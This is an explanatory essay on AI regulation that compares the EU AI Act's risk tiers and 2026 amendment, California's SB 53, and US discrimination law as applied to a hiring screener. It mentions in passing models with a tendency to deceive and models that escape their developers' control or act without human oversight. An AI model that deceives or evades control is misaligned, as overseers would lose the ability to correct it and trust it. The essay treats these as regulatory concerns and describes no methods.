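# Regulating AI by risk of use, by specific harm or by capability: discrimination, transparency and human oversight rules compared

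## What does it mean to regulate AI by risk, by harm or by capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that normally take human intelligence, such as writing text or judging a job application. Much of the law that governs it is older than the technology and never mentions it. For example, an employer who discriminates illegally breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Statutes about AI itself are recent. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and several American states have passed narrower laws.

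Lawmakers have regulated AI in three main ways. Use-based regulation sets duties according to what people do with an AI system, so the rules are stricter for hiring or lending than for filtering spam. Harm-specific rules each target one injury, such as discrimination or a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image of a real person), however simple or advanced the technology. Capability-based regulation covers the most powerful models, however people use them. Closely related is entity-based regulation, which places duties on a company because of its size or spending.

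People defend every one of these as a response to risk, which makes "risk" a slippery word in this debate.

### Risk, and two meanings of "risk-based"

The AI Act's definition of risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The Act does not prescribe a formula, but the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

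One hypothetical AI system has a one-in-ten chance of harming 100 people, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance of harming a million. Each would harm ten people on average. A government still has reason to treat them differently, because it can check the first probability against last year's records but must rely on an estimate for the second. If the true chance in the second case is a hundred times higher than estimated, the average rises from ten people to a thousand.

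Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that certain AI technologies pose deep uncertainties more than risks, because nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. This is a serious objection to applying a risk formula to an unprecedented disaster. It has less force for hiring or credit, where there are thousands of decisions and an auditor can count the mistakes.

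"Risk-based" regulation is older than AI. Fry traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers worried about over-regulation and wanted inspectors to spend their limited time where the danger was greatest. European meat inspectors adopted a version of it, examining animals more closely if they showed signs of a risk to public health. Australia's financial regulator has used another version since 1999, which treats a firm's own managers as the first line of defence. These arrangements have so little in common that Fry finds no agreed set of practices that the term describes.

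In its narrow sense, risk-based regulation of AI means a law that sorts uses into tiers by how dangerous they are. The AI Act's tiers run from prohibited uses down to minimal-risk ones. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German regulator's guide to the Act, describes the principle as stricter rules for higher risk and lists spam filters and computer games among the many applications that face few rules or none.

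In the broad sense, a law is risk-based if its burdens are proportional to the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats this proportionality as a mark of good regulation in general. A law about very large AI models can meet that standard without ranking uses by risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to developers of such models, and its opening findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

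The two senses came into conflict in California in September 2024. The legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from models above a certain cost and amount of computation. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should start from cost and computation or from a system's actual risks, and objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. The bill's supporters were also concerned with risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most of them regarded the computation figure as a rough proxy for the next generation of powerful models. The two sides disagreed about which fact about a system best indicates its danger. Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, which again starts from computation.

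Even the AI Act, the usual example of risk-based law, is a hybrid. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. "Use-based" is therefore a more precise name than "risk-based" for the part that ranks uses.

### Triggers and duties

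Bommasani and colleagues suggest that, to a first approximation, designing a regulation means deciding which entities must comply with which obligations. This involves choosing both a trigger, which is the fact that brings a person or company under the law, and a duty, which is what that person or company must then do. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the two separately. They argue for a trigger based on how much a company spends on AI, but take no position on the duties, which they think could be light or strict.

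Bommasani and colleagues collect examples of the different triggers that other fields use. American businesses with ten or fewer employees are exempt from some record-keeping about workplace injuries. Limits on lead in children's products depend on a laboratory measurement of the product. Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny. For AI models, lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability.

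The table below compares four triggers across five common duties. Its entries are the AI Act, SB 53, ordinary discrimination law and HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending.

| Trigger | Avoid discrimination | Disclose | Keep a human in charge | Test | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A use | HB 1709 (bill) | AI Act | AI Act | AI Act | AI Act |
| A harm | Discrimination law | | | | |
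| A model's capability | | AI Act, SB 53 | | AI Act | AI Act, SB 53 |
| A company's size | | SB 53 | | SB 53 | SB 53 |

SB 53 appears in two rows because it has two tests. In the text that AGORA reproduces, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish some basic facts about the model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million the year before, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, assess its models for that risk and disclose summaries of the results.

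The empty cells mostly reflect lawmakers' choices. A parliament could, for instance, order every company above a certain size to keep a person in charge of its AI decisions. The harm row has few entries for a better reason, which is that a rule against a specific harm often imposes only the duty to avoid causing it, and the company must work out how.

### Before or after the harm

Duties also differ in when they apply. Ex ante duties, such as testing, documentation and approval, apply before anything has gone wrong, while ex post measures, such as lawsuits, fines and appeals, apply afterwards. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) quotes law professor Margot Kaminski, who observes that risk regulation is usually ex ante and concerned with aggregate outcomes. Such a regulator would check a hiring tool's error rate across all applicants, but an applicant who lost a job to one of those errors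 needs a complaint procedure or a court.

Some scholars think AI law relies too much on ex ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) called the draft AI Act a radical departure from earlier technology policy because it borrowed its method from product safety law. They proposed legal liability as the main instrument instead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even a sophisticated list of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. This is a good argument for having remedies ready but a weaker one for dropping precautions, since a lawsuit requires an injury and a defendant able to pay for it, and a large enough disaster could leave no such defendant. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

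How much a legislature can rely on after-the-fact remedies depends on the kind of harm. A foreseeable harm, as the term is used here, is of a known kind, such as wrongful rejections by hiring software, and recurs often enough for people to count it and trace it to a use. Catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties from an engineered disease, is rare and very large, with little or no past record to learn from. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a similar split in the evidence, which is now robust for harms from AI-generated media but consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. This creates what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

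Statutes do not always use the words this way. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident of certain listed kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A harm can be legally foreseeable even if it has never happened.

### One model, many products

Older AI was mostly narrow, meaning that each program did one job, such as playing chess. A general-purpose model can do a wide variety of tasks because its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, images or other material, from which it learns patterns that are useful for many of them. The same model can summarise a contract, write computer code or mark an essay, and the user switches between tasks by changing the written instructions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

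Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. So most other companies rent access to somebody else's model, connect their own software to it over the internet, add instructions and a user interface, and sell the result as a product. Lawyers and engineers therefore distinguish the model from the system around it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, filters and web access.

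Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment screener. Its software sends each CV, with the job description and scoring instructions, to a frontier model that another company trained. The model returns a score out of 100 and a short summary. An employer buys the screener, receives 400 applications for one post, and has a recruiter read the 30 with the highest scores. The employer rejects the other 370 applicants.

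The three businesses in this chain fill two legal roles. A developer, which the AI Act calls a "provider", builds or supplies an AI system or model. A deployer uses one on or for other people. The frontier company is the developer of the model, the small firm is the developer of the screener, and the employer is the deployer. The applicants, who are the people a bad score hurts, have no role in the chain.

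A rule triggered by use applies to both the small firm and the employer, because the screener is made for hiring. The AI Act's rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the developer sets out in its instructions and sales material. The Act lists employment as a high-risk area, though those rules only begin to apply in December 2027. A frontier company that sells a model for general work has normally named no such purpose, so the hiring rules mostly don't apply to it. It can be unclear what counts as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan read HB 1709 as broad enough to cover a small business that merely advertises a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

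They also object that a model's most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, where the firms that use the model cannot see or fix them. Bias is a milder case of the same problem. The small firm can submit one CV under a man's name and then a woman's and compare the scores, but it cannot see the model's training data. The frontier company may not know that anyone is using its model to rank job applicants.

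When regulation is triggered by harm, the legal inquiry begins after an applicant has been rejected and traces who was responsible. The employer made the decision, so it is the first party to face liability. Whether the small firm shares that liability depends on the jurisdiction, and a claim against the frontier company would be harder to make. Kretschmer and colleagues want the law to divide liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm came from. Any claim depends on somebody suspecting a wrong, and an applicant who receives a form letter may never learn that software ranked her 212th.

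A rule triggered by capability applies only to the frontier company, at least as long as the small firm doesn't modify the model. (Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want separate duties for firms that do.) In SB 53, the resulting duties concern help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. Such duties have little to do with recruitment, and a company could meet all of them while its model marked down women's CVs. A strict law on hiring software, in turn, does not address whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen.

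Which companies a size-based rule covers depends on how it measures size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, which would include the frontier company in the example but not the other two. Revenue alone would be a poor measure. Bommasani and colleagues warn that general measures of size can cover established companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. If the employer in the example were a supermarket chain, it could fall under a frontier law because it bought a screener. SB 53 avoids this by applying its revenue test only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

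## How does a law that ranks AI uses by risk work, and are the ranks right?

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. The EU bans the practices in the top tier, and the European Commission's overview of the Act lists nine. They include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database, and using AI to read people's emotions at work or in school. The ninth ban covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It did not take effect until 2 December 2026.

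The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after meeting a long list of requirements. Below them are systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose developers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else is minimal-risk and has almost no duties under the Act. The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, belongs to both middle tiers.

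Most of the dispute about the Act's design concerns the high-risk tier, which carries most of the work and most of the cost.

### Getting into the high-risk tier

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI that helps control a surgical robot is an example.

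The other route is a list, Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) name the eight areas it covers:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III names particular uses within each of these areas, and only those uses can be high-risk by this route. It lists scoring a person's credit, for example, but not a company's. The Commission's guidelines of May 2026 are the most detailed account of how it reads the Act, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

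A system's risk tier depends on the developer's stated purpose for it. Actual use doesn't matter at this stage, because the developer has to classify the system before selling it. Having a human make the decision doesn't change the system's purpose, and the European Commission warns developers that they cannot lower a system's tier just by requiring human involvement.

This test could be easy to evade if a developer kept quiet about what its system was for, so the draft guidelines try to prevent that. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A company can't rely on terms of service that forbid hiring decisions if its advertisements show the product ranking job candidates. A frontier company that sells a finished chatbot therefore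 has to be more careful than one that sells only a model.

Responsibility can also pass from a system's developer to the organisation using it. For example, an employer might set up an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs, even though its developer had clearly limited it to drafting and translation. The employer has then changed the chatbot's intended purpose and may take on the developer's duties for the resulting high-risk system.

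### The exemption

Some systems on the Annex III list do very little. Article 6(3) of the Act therefore lets a developer take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
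- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents.

The common idea is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The one exception is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

The recruitment screener from the previous section, which gives each CV a score out of 100, is clearly high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers software for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and the screener does the last two. The draft guidelines rule out both of the exemption conditions that might fit, because scoring or ranking is more than a narrow procedural task and evaluating an individual case is more than preparation. It therefore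 wouldn't help the developer to argue that the screener only does preparatory work for the recruiter, who reads the top 30 CVs. The screener also profiles every applicant, which would make it high-risk even if one of those conditions applied. Angene (2026) makes the same point to employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, which says that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

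Admission to education is on the list, but some systems used in it only sort forms into fixed categories, without assessing any child. One example is a system that sorts school applications by the year or level of education each pupil has applied for. The European Commission describes this as a narrow procedural task, so the developer can claim the exemption. The exemption would no longer apply if the developer added a label marking some applications as "strong".

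Software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions is a harder case. Checking past decisions is one of the four conditions for exemption, and a tool that compares officials' completed decisions on benefits can qualify if it does not assess the officials themselves. But the software in the Commission's hiring example also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system is high-risk, even though the listed use exists mainly to protect applicants rather than recruiters.

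The developer makes this assessment itself. It must write down its reasoning before selling the system, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. Developers have an interest in finding that the exemption applies. To counter this, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly and assesses linked components together, so that a company cannot exempt a screener by splitting it into modules that each look harmless.

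### What the developer and the employer must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked. The duties for high-risk systems begin with risk management, in Article 9. The company that makes the screener must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures against them. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and revise the analysis as information comes in from customers. One obvious risk is that the screener gives low scores to people who took time off to raise children. Another is that a busy employer rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their CVs.

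The firm must then test the screener against metrics and probability thresholds it chose beforehand, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The Act does not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. Other articles cover training data quality, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy and security.

The system must then go through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. For the screener, the firm does this itself: it examines its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration, attaches the CE conformity mark and registers the system. It must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial change to the screener. Among the systems covered by Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor, and their developers can sometimes avoid this by following official standards. AI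 in regulated products goes through the assessment required by the product's own safety law.

The deployer carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system, describing how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. A city council that buys the screener must do this. A supermarket chain normally doesn't have to, because Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. So whether an applicant gets this protection depends on who is hiring, even though the software and the possible harm are the same.

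*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure is second-hand, and its effect on a small firm depends heavily on how much of the work is one-off and how much is recurring. Because the estimate is per system, not per sale, the burden is greatest for a company with few customers. The maker of a screening tool with 20 buyers would have to recover up to about €2,000 from each, compared with about €20 if it had 2,000 buyers.

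It is harder to establish how many systems this cost will apply to. The European Commission says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. It would be more useful to know how many developers with a system on the Annex III list claim the exemption. The EU database could eventually show this, because both high-risk and exempted systems must appear there.

### The 2026 amendment

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, the Council of member governments approved it on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. (A European Parliament briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May, before either vote.) The regulation entered into force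 on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

The regulation gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, it requires a developer to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it must decide what "appropriate" means without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

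According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The first standard, on how a developer should manage quality, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in preparation. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

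The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the remaining documents are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027, and the EU will have to choose between enforcing vague duties and postponing them a second time.

Unelected technical committees write the standards, and when they define how much testing is enough, they partly decide how much risk the public must tolerate. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the openness of this process with the Commission on 27 November.

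Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time. She believes the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and objects that the same excessive demands will still arrive later. She is largely right that little has changed for a company that makes hiring or credit software, since the list of uses and the main duties are the same. The amendment does simplify paperwork for smaller companies, shorten the database entry for exempted systems and let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments.

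Her description fits products less well. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger someone. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, it may lift duties that sector laws already cover. These changes alter which rules manufacturers follow, whatever their effect on safety.

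The delay can also have permanent effects, because a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the amendment's recitals, a single sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. The screener's developer could sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. The exemption may end sooner than that, because software changes constantly and replacing the frontier model behind the screener might well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Still, the delay gives developers 16 more months to put systems on the market under the old conditions.

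### Does the list follow the risk?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that the AI Act is not a true example of it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite his criticism that the Act's risk categories are rigid and fixed in advance, and that developers mostly certify their own compliance.

Critics object mainly that nobody measures the risk of the particular system. Legislators listed the uses they considered typically dangerous, and a system with a listed use is high-risk whether or not it endangers anyone. They had little evidence for their choices. When it proposed the Act, the Commission acknowledged that good data on harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation. Parliament and the Council then added uses during the negotiations with little explanation. Nobody systematically weighed the benefits of a use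 against its dangers either, so a tool that helps more people than it harms is ranked no lower for it.

A fixed list can cover harmless tools, such as one that tidies the wording of a recruiter's notes, and miss risky ones, such as software that gives patients medical advice but does not legally count as a medical device. In one of the European Commission's examples, a bank uses AI to judge the personal finances of a business owner who is backing a company loan. The system is not high-risk, because the main beneficiary of the loan is the company. The same assessment for a personal loan would be high-risk, even though the owner could lose just as much money in either case.

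The Commission defends the list as a way to keep the law proportionate. It stresses that only a limited set of uses is high-risk, that most AI in the eight areas does not face the heavy duties, and that the Article 6(3) exemption deals with individual cases. High-risk uses also remain legal. A tool for tidying notes could qualify for the exemption because it improves finished human work. Its developer would then have to write an assessment and fill in a database entry, which is much less of a burden than €40,000 of compliance work.

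But the exemption is less of an individual assessment than this defence suggests. It is in effect a second fixed list, of exceptions to the first. In the same draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that the four conditions are the whole test, with no separate inquiry into whether a system is dangerous. A system that meets one condition may leave the tier even though some risks remain, and a developer could not get a scoring tool exempted by proving that it was safe.

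A better defence of fixed lists is that they are easier to apply than individual assessments. If regulators assessed each system, they would have to study every hiring and credit tool in Europe before knowing which rules applied, and several countries were late even in appointing their regulators. If developers did it, they would be judging their own products on a much vaguer question than whether the software ranks job applicants. With a list, a small firm can usually find its tier in an afternoon, and the answer is the same in Portugal and Finland. The drawback is that some systems will be put in the wrong tier. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many, which nobody can know until the rules are being applied.

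Lists can also change. The European Commission points out that it must review Annex III every year and can add, amend or remove uses without a new statute, though Parliament or the Council can block it. It must consider the likely benefits of any use it might add, so the weighing of benefits against risks that was missing at the start could happen later. Full legislation can be slow, as the only addition so far to the banned practices shows. Apps that "undress" people in photographs were already common when legislators agreed on the original Act, but the ban on them came more than two years after the Act was published. Updating Annex III should be quicker, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will be.

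### Is risk the right measure?

Other critics doubt that a better list would solve the problem. Margot Kaminski argues that risk regulation presumes the technology will be deployed. Regulators therefore focus on making a system safe enough to use, and the procedure leaves little room for people who think nobody should build it at all. Levy and Perl cite her warning about "techno-correctionism", the habit of treating a harmful technology as something to repair. The high-risk tier fits this description, because a developer that finds a problem in its emotion-reading or exam-monitoring software must reduce the risk and document what it did, and can then bring the software to market.

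The EU has banned some AI practices because it decided that no safeguard was good enough, and it has since added to the list. But legislators make these decisions for whole categories of practices. Individual developers write their own risk analyses, so they will rarely conclude that their product should not exist.

Kaminski also objects that risk is a poor measure of harms to dignity and equality. Risk analysis deals with totals, so it accepts any harm that stays below some level. That makes sense for a brake that fails once in many millions of uses, but less sense for rights. If software humiliates one disabled applicant, her treatment is not acceptable just because 10,000 others had no complaint, and a court hearing her case would not ask about them. Defenders can answer that the Act names fundamental rights alongside health and safety and leaves discrimination and data protection law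 in force, so she can still sue. They can also point to the fundamental rights impact assessment, though most private employers never have to carry one out. This answer is reasonable but limited, because it relies on other laws for protection that a risk tier cannot provide.

Sangchul Park, another legal scholar, objects to imposing one package of duties on systems that have little in common. AI that controls a city's water supply and AI that ranks CVs are both on the Annex III list, so their developers face the same articles on risk management, data, oversight and accuracy, even though the expertise and tests for one are of little use for the other. A failure in the water system is physical, and engineers can usually agree that it happened, whereas a bad CV ranking may be invisible and even experts can disagree about what a fair one is.

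The Act's drafters left room to adapt its duties to different systems. Accuracy need only be "appropriate", and human oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the requirements can differ between AI in a pump and AI used in recruitment. This leaves the real decisions to standards and guidance, which is why their absence has been so damaging. The 2026 amendment partly addresses Park's point for products by returning machinery to its own safety rules. It makes no similar change to Annex III, whose eight areas are still subject to the same set of duties.

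### Certifying a failure rate

All these disputes become sharper when people ask how much risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl observe that no major framework, in Europe or elsewhere, answers this in measurable terms. The AI Act requires developers to test against thresholds they choose themselves. Two makers of hiring software could therefore comply with the same article while accepting very different error rates.

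One proposal is to separate the political decision from the technical one. A public authority would first set the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions in which the system must work. This choice would be public, much as a speed limit reflects a society's implicit decision about how many accidents it will accept. Statistical tests would then determine whether the system stays within that failure rate under those conditions.

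The tests use only the AI's inputs and outputs. A tester takes an input that the system handles correctly, makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often a random alteration would cause an error. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin in case the sample was unrepresentative. The system passes only if the total is no higher than the permitted error rate.

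The margin comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. In its simplest form it gives:

upper limit on failure rate = measured rate + √( ln(1/α) ÷ 2n )

Here n is the number of inputs in the sample and α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Suppose an authority allowed CV screeners a failure rate of 5%, and one failed 3% of the time in testing. To be 99% confident that its true rate was under 5%, the tester would need a margin of two percentage points. That would take a sample of about 5,800 CVs, which a small firm could manage.

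Levy and Perl's main example is much more demanding. They imagine an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise, and they apply aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Hoeffding's inequality shows in advance how much testing this would require, which they present as an advantage. But a margin of one in a billion would require testing on more than two quintillion images (2 followed by 18 zeros), even if the system never made a mistake. The method as described looks practical for modest failure rates but hopeless for the extremely low ones that aviation demands. Levy and Perl call the braking case a proof of concept and have not used the method to certify a real system.

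The evidence for the tests themselves is better, within limits. On small aviation networks of about 300 artificial neurons, the estimates came within 1% of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours. When researchers introduced typing errors into text given to language models, the confidence scores often did not follow a bell curve. The estimates were still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points, but the formal guarantee that a regulator would want no longer held. This matters because the recruitment screener, like the most common sort of new AI product, runs on a language model.

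The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. The method measures stability, meaning whether small changes to the input produce a wrong answer. Levy and Perl state that it does not cover fairness, explainability or conditions outside the tested range. A CV-screening system that took ten points off every woman's CV, whatever the font or layout, would be stable and could still earn its certificate.

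## What can laws against one harm do, and how far does discrimination law reach?

Every harm-specific rule defines an injury, assigns responsibility for it and provides a remedy, such as damages or a fine. Discrimination law works this way, so a CV screener that consistently marks women down can be illegal even if it passes a stability test.

Sexual deepfakes are a simple case. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a photograph or a realistic fake. Anyone who does so can go to prison. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

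The American law helps victims get images taken down, whereas the EU's new ban is meant to stop people from making them. The ban applies to the AI systems that produce the images. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, describes it as covering realistic sexual images, audio and video of identifiable people. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

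These rules target a clear wrong, so nobody has to argue about how risky the technology is in general. They may not need a definition of AI either. The American statute covers fakes made by any technological means, so it applies to a forger who uses ordinary photo-editing software as well as one who uses an AI model. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) describes the thinking behind this approach, which is that AI mostly reproduces problems that already existed in each field, so governments should adapt the law of that field. For systems that distribute opportunities such as jobs and loans, Park would make fairness and explainability the regulatory goals and reserve safety rules for machines that act on their own.

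The weakness of a law against one harm is that somebody has to recognise the harm first. Sexual deepfakes began to spread online in 2017, but Congress did not pass a national law against publishing them until 2025, and the EU took a year longer to ban the tools used to make them. Discrimination is a better test of what harm-specific rules can do, because legislators recognised it as a wrong decades before anyone used AI to hire.

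### Intent and impact

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. The most obvious violation is intentional discrimination, which means treating people worse because of one of these traits.

Employers can use software to discriminate intentionally. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its recruitment software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. One applicant discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later date. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

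Few employers would write such an instruction today. A language model that gives women lower scores has usually picked up the pattern in training, without anyone choosing it or knowing about it. The law on intentional discrimination fits that situation poorly, which is why disparate impact matters so much for AI. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces a much worse outcome for a protected group.

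JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the disparate impact doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company without requiring proof of a racist motive, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. EU law has a close equivalent called indirect discrimination.

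A disparate impact alone does not make a practice illegal. Knappenberger (2026) sets out the usual order of proof in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. Applicants must show a significant statistical disparity and identify the policy that caused it. The employer can then defend the policy by showing it serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative exists. A fire service can therefore test whether recruits can carry a heavy hose, even if fewer women pass, as long as the job requires it and no less discriminatory test would do.

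### The four-fifths rule

American agencies have used a simple rule of thumb for spotting a disparity since 1978. It compares the rates at which two groups pass a selection step:

impact ratio = pass rate of the group with the lower rate ÷ pass rate of the group with the higher rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screener passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. That is below four-fifths (0.8), so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of a disparate impact. If 48 women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

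The rule is easy to apply but doesn't account for sample size. If the screener had no bias and the groups were equally qualified, a gap as large as 60 to 40 would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The ratio is also 0.67 for the employer whose recruiter reads only the top 30 of 400 CVs, if half the applicants are women and the top 30 contains 18 men and 12 women. But a random choice of 30 CVs would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The employer would need results from several vacancies to distinguish bias from chance.

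The opposite error happens with large numbers of applicants. If a national retailer's screener passes 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.84 and the rule does not flag it. But if 50,000 women applied, 4,000 more of them would have passed at the men's rate. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well as the ratio.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Pass rates are only one way to judge fairness. An employer might care more about precision, the share of applicants passed by the tool who are qualified. Applicants might care about the miss rate, the share of qualified applicants it rejects. Another measure is the false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants it passes. People would naturally want all of these measures to be equal for any two groups, such as men and women.

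That is usually impossible if the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group is qualified. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the relationship in 2017:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The table below shows a tool with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both groups, each with 1,000 applicants.

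| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |
| Overall pass rate | 50% | 20% |

The tool is equally precise for both groups and rejects the same share of qualified people in each. Yet an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to pass as an unqualified person in group B. The tool's impact ratio is 0.4, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

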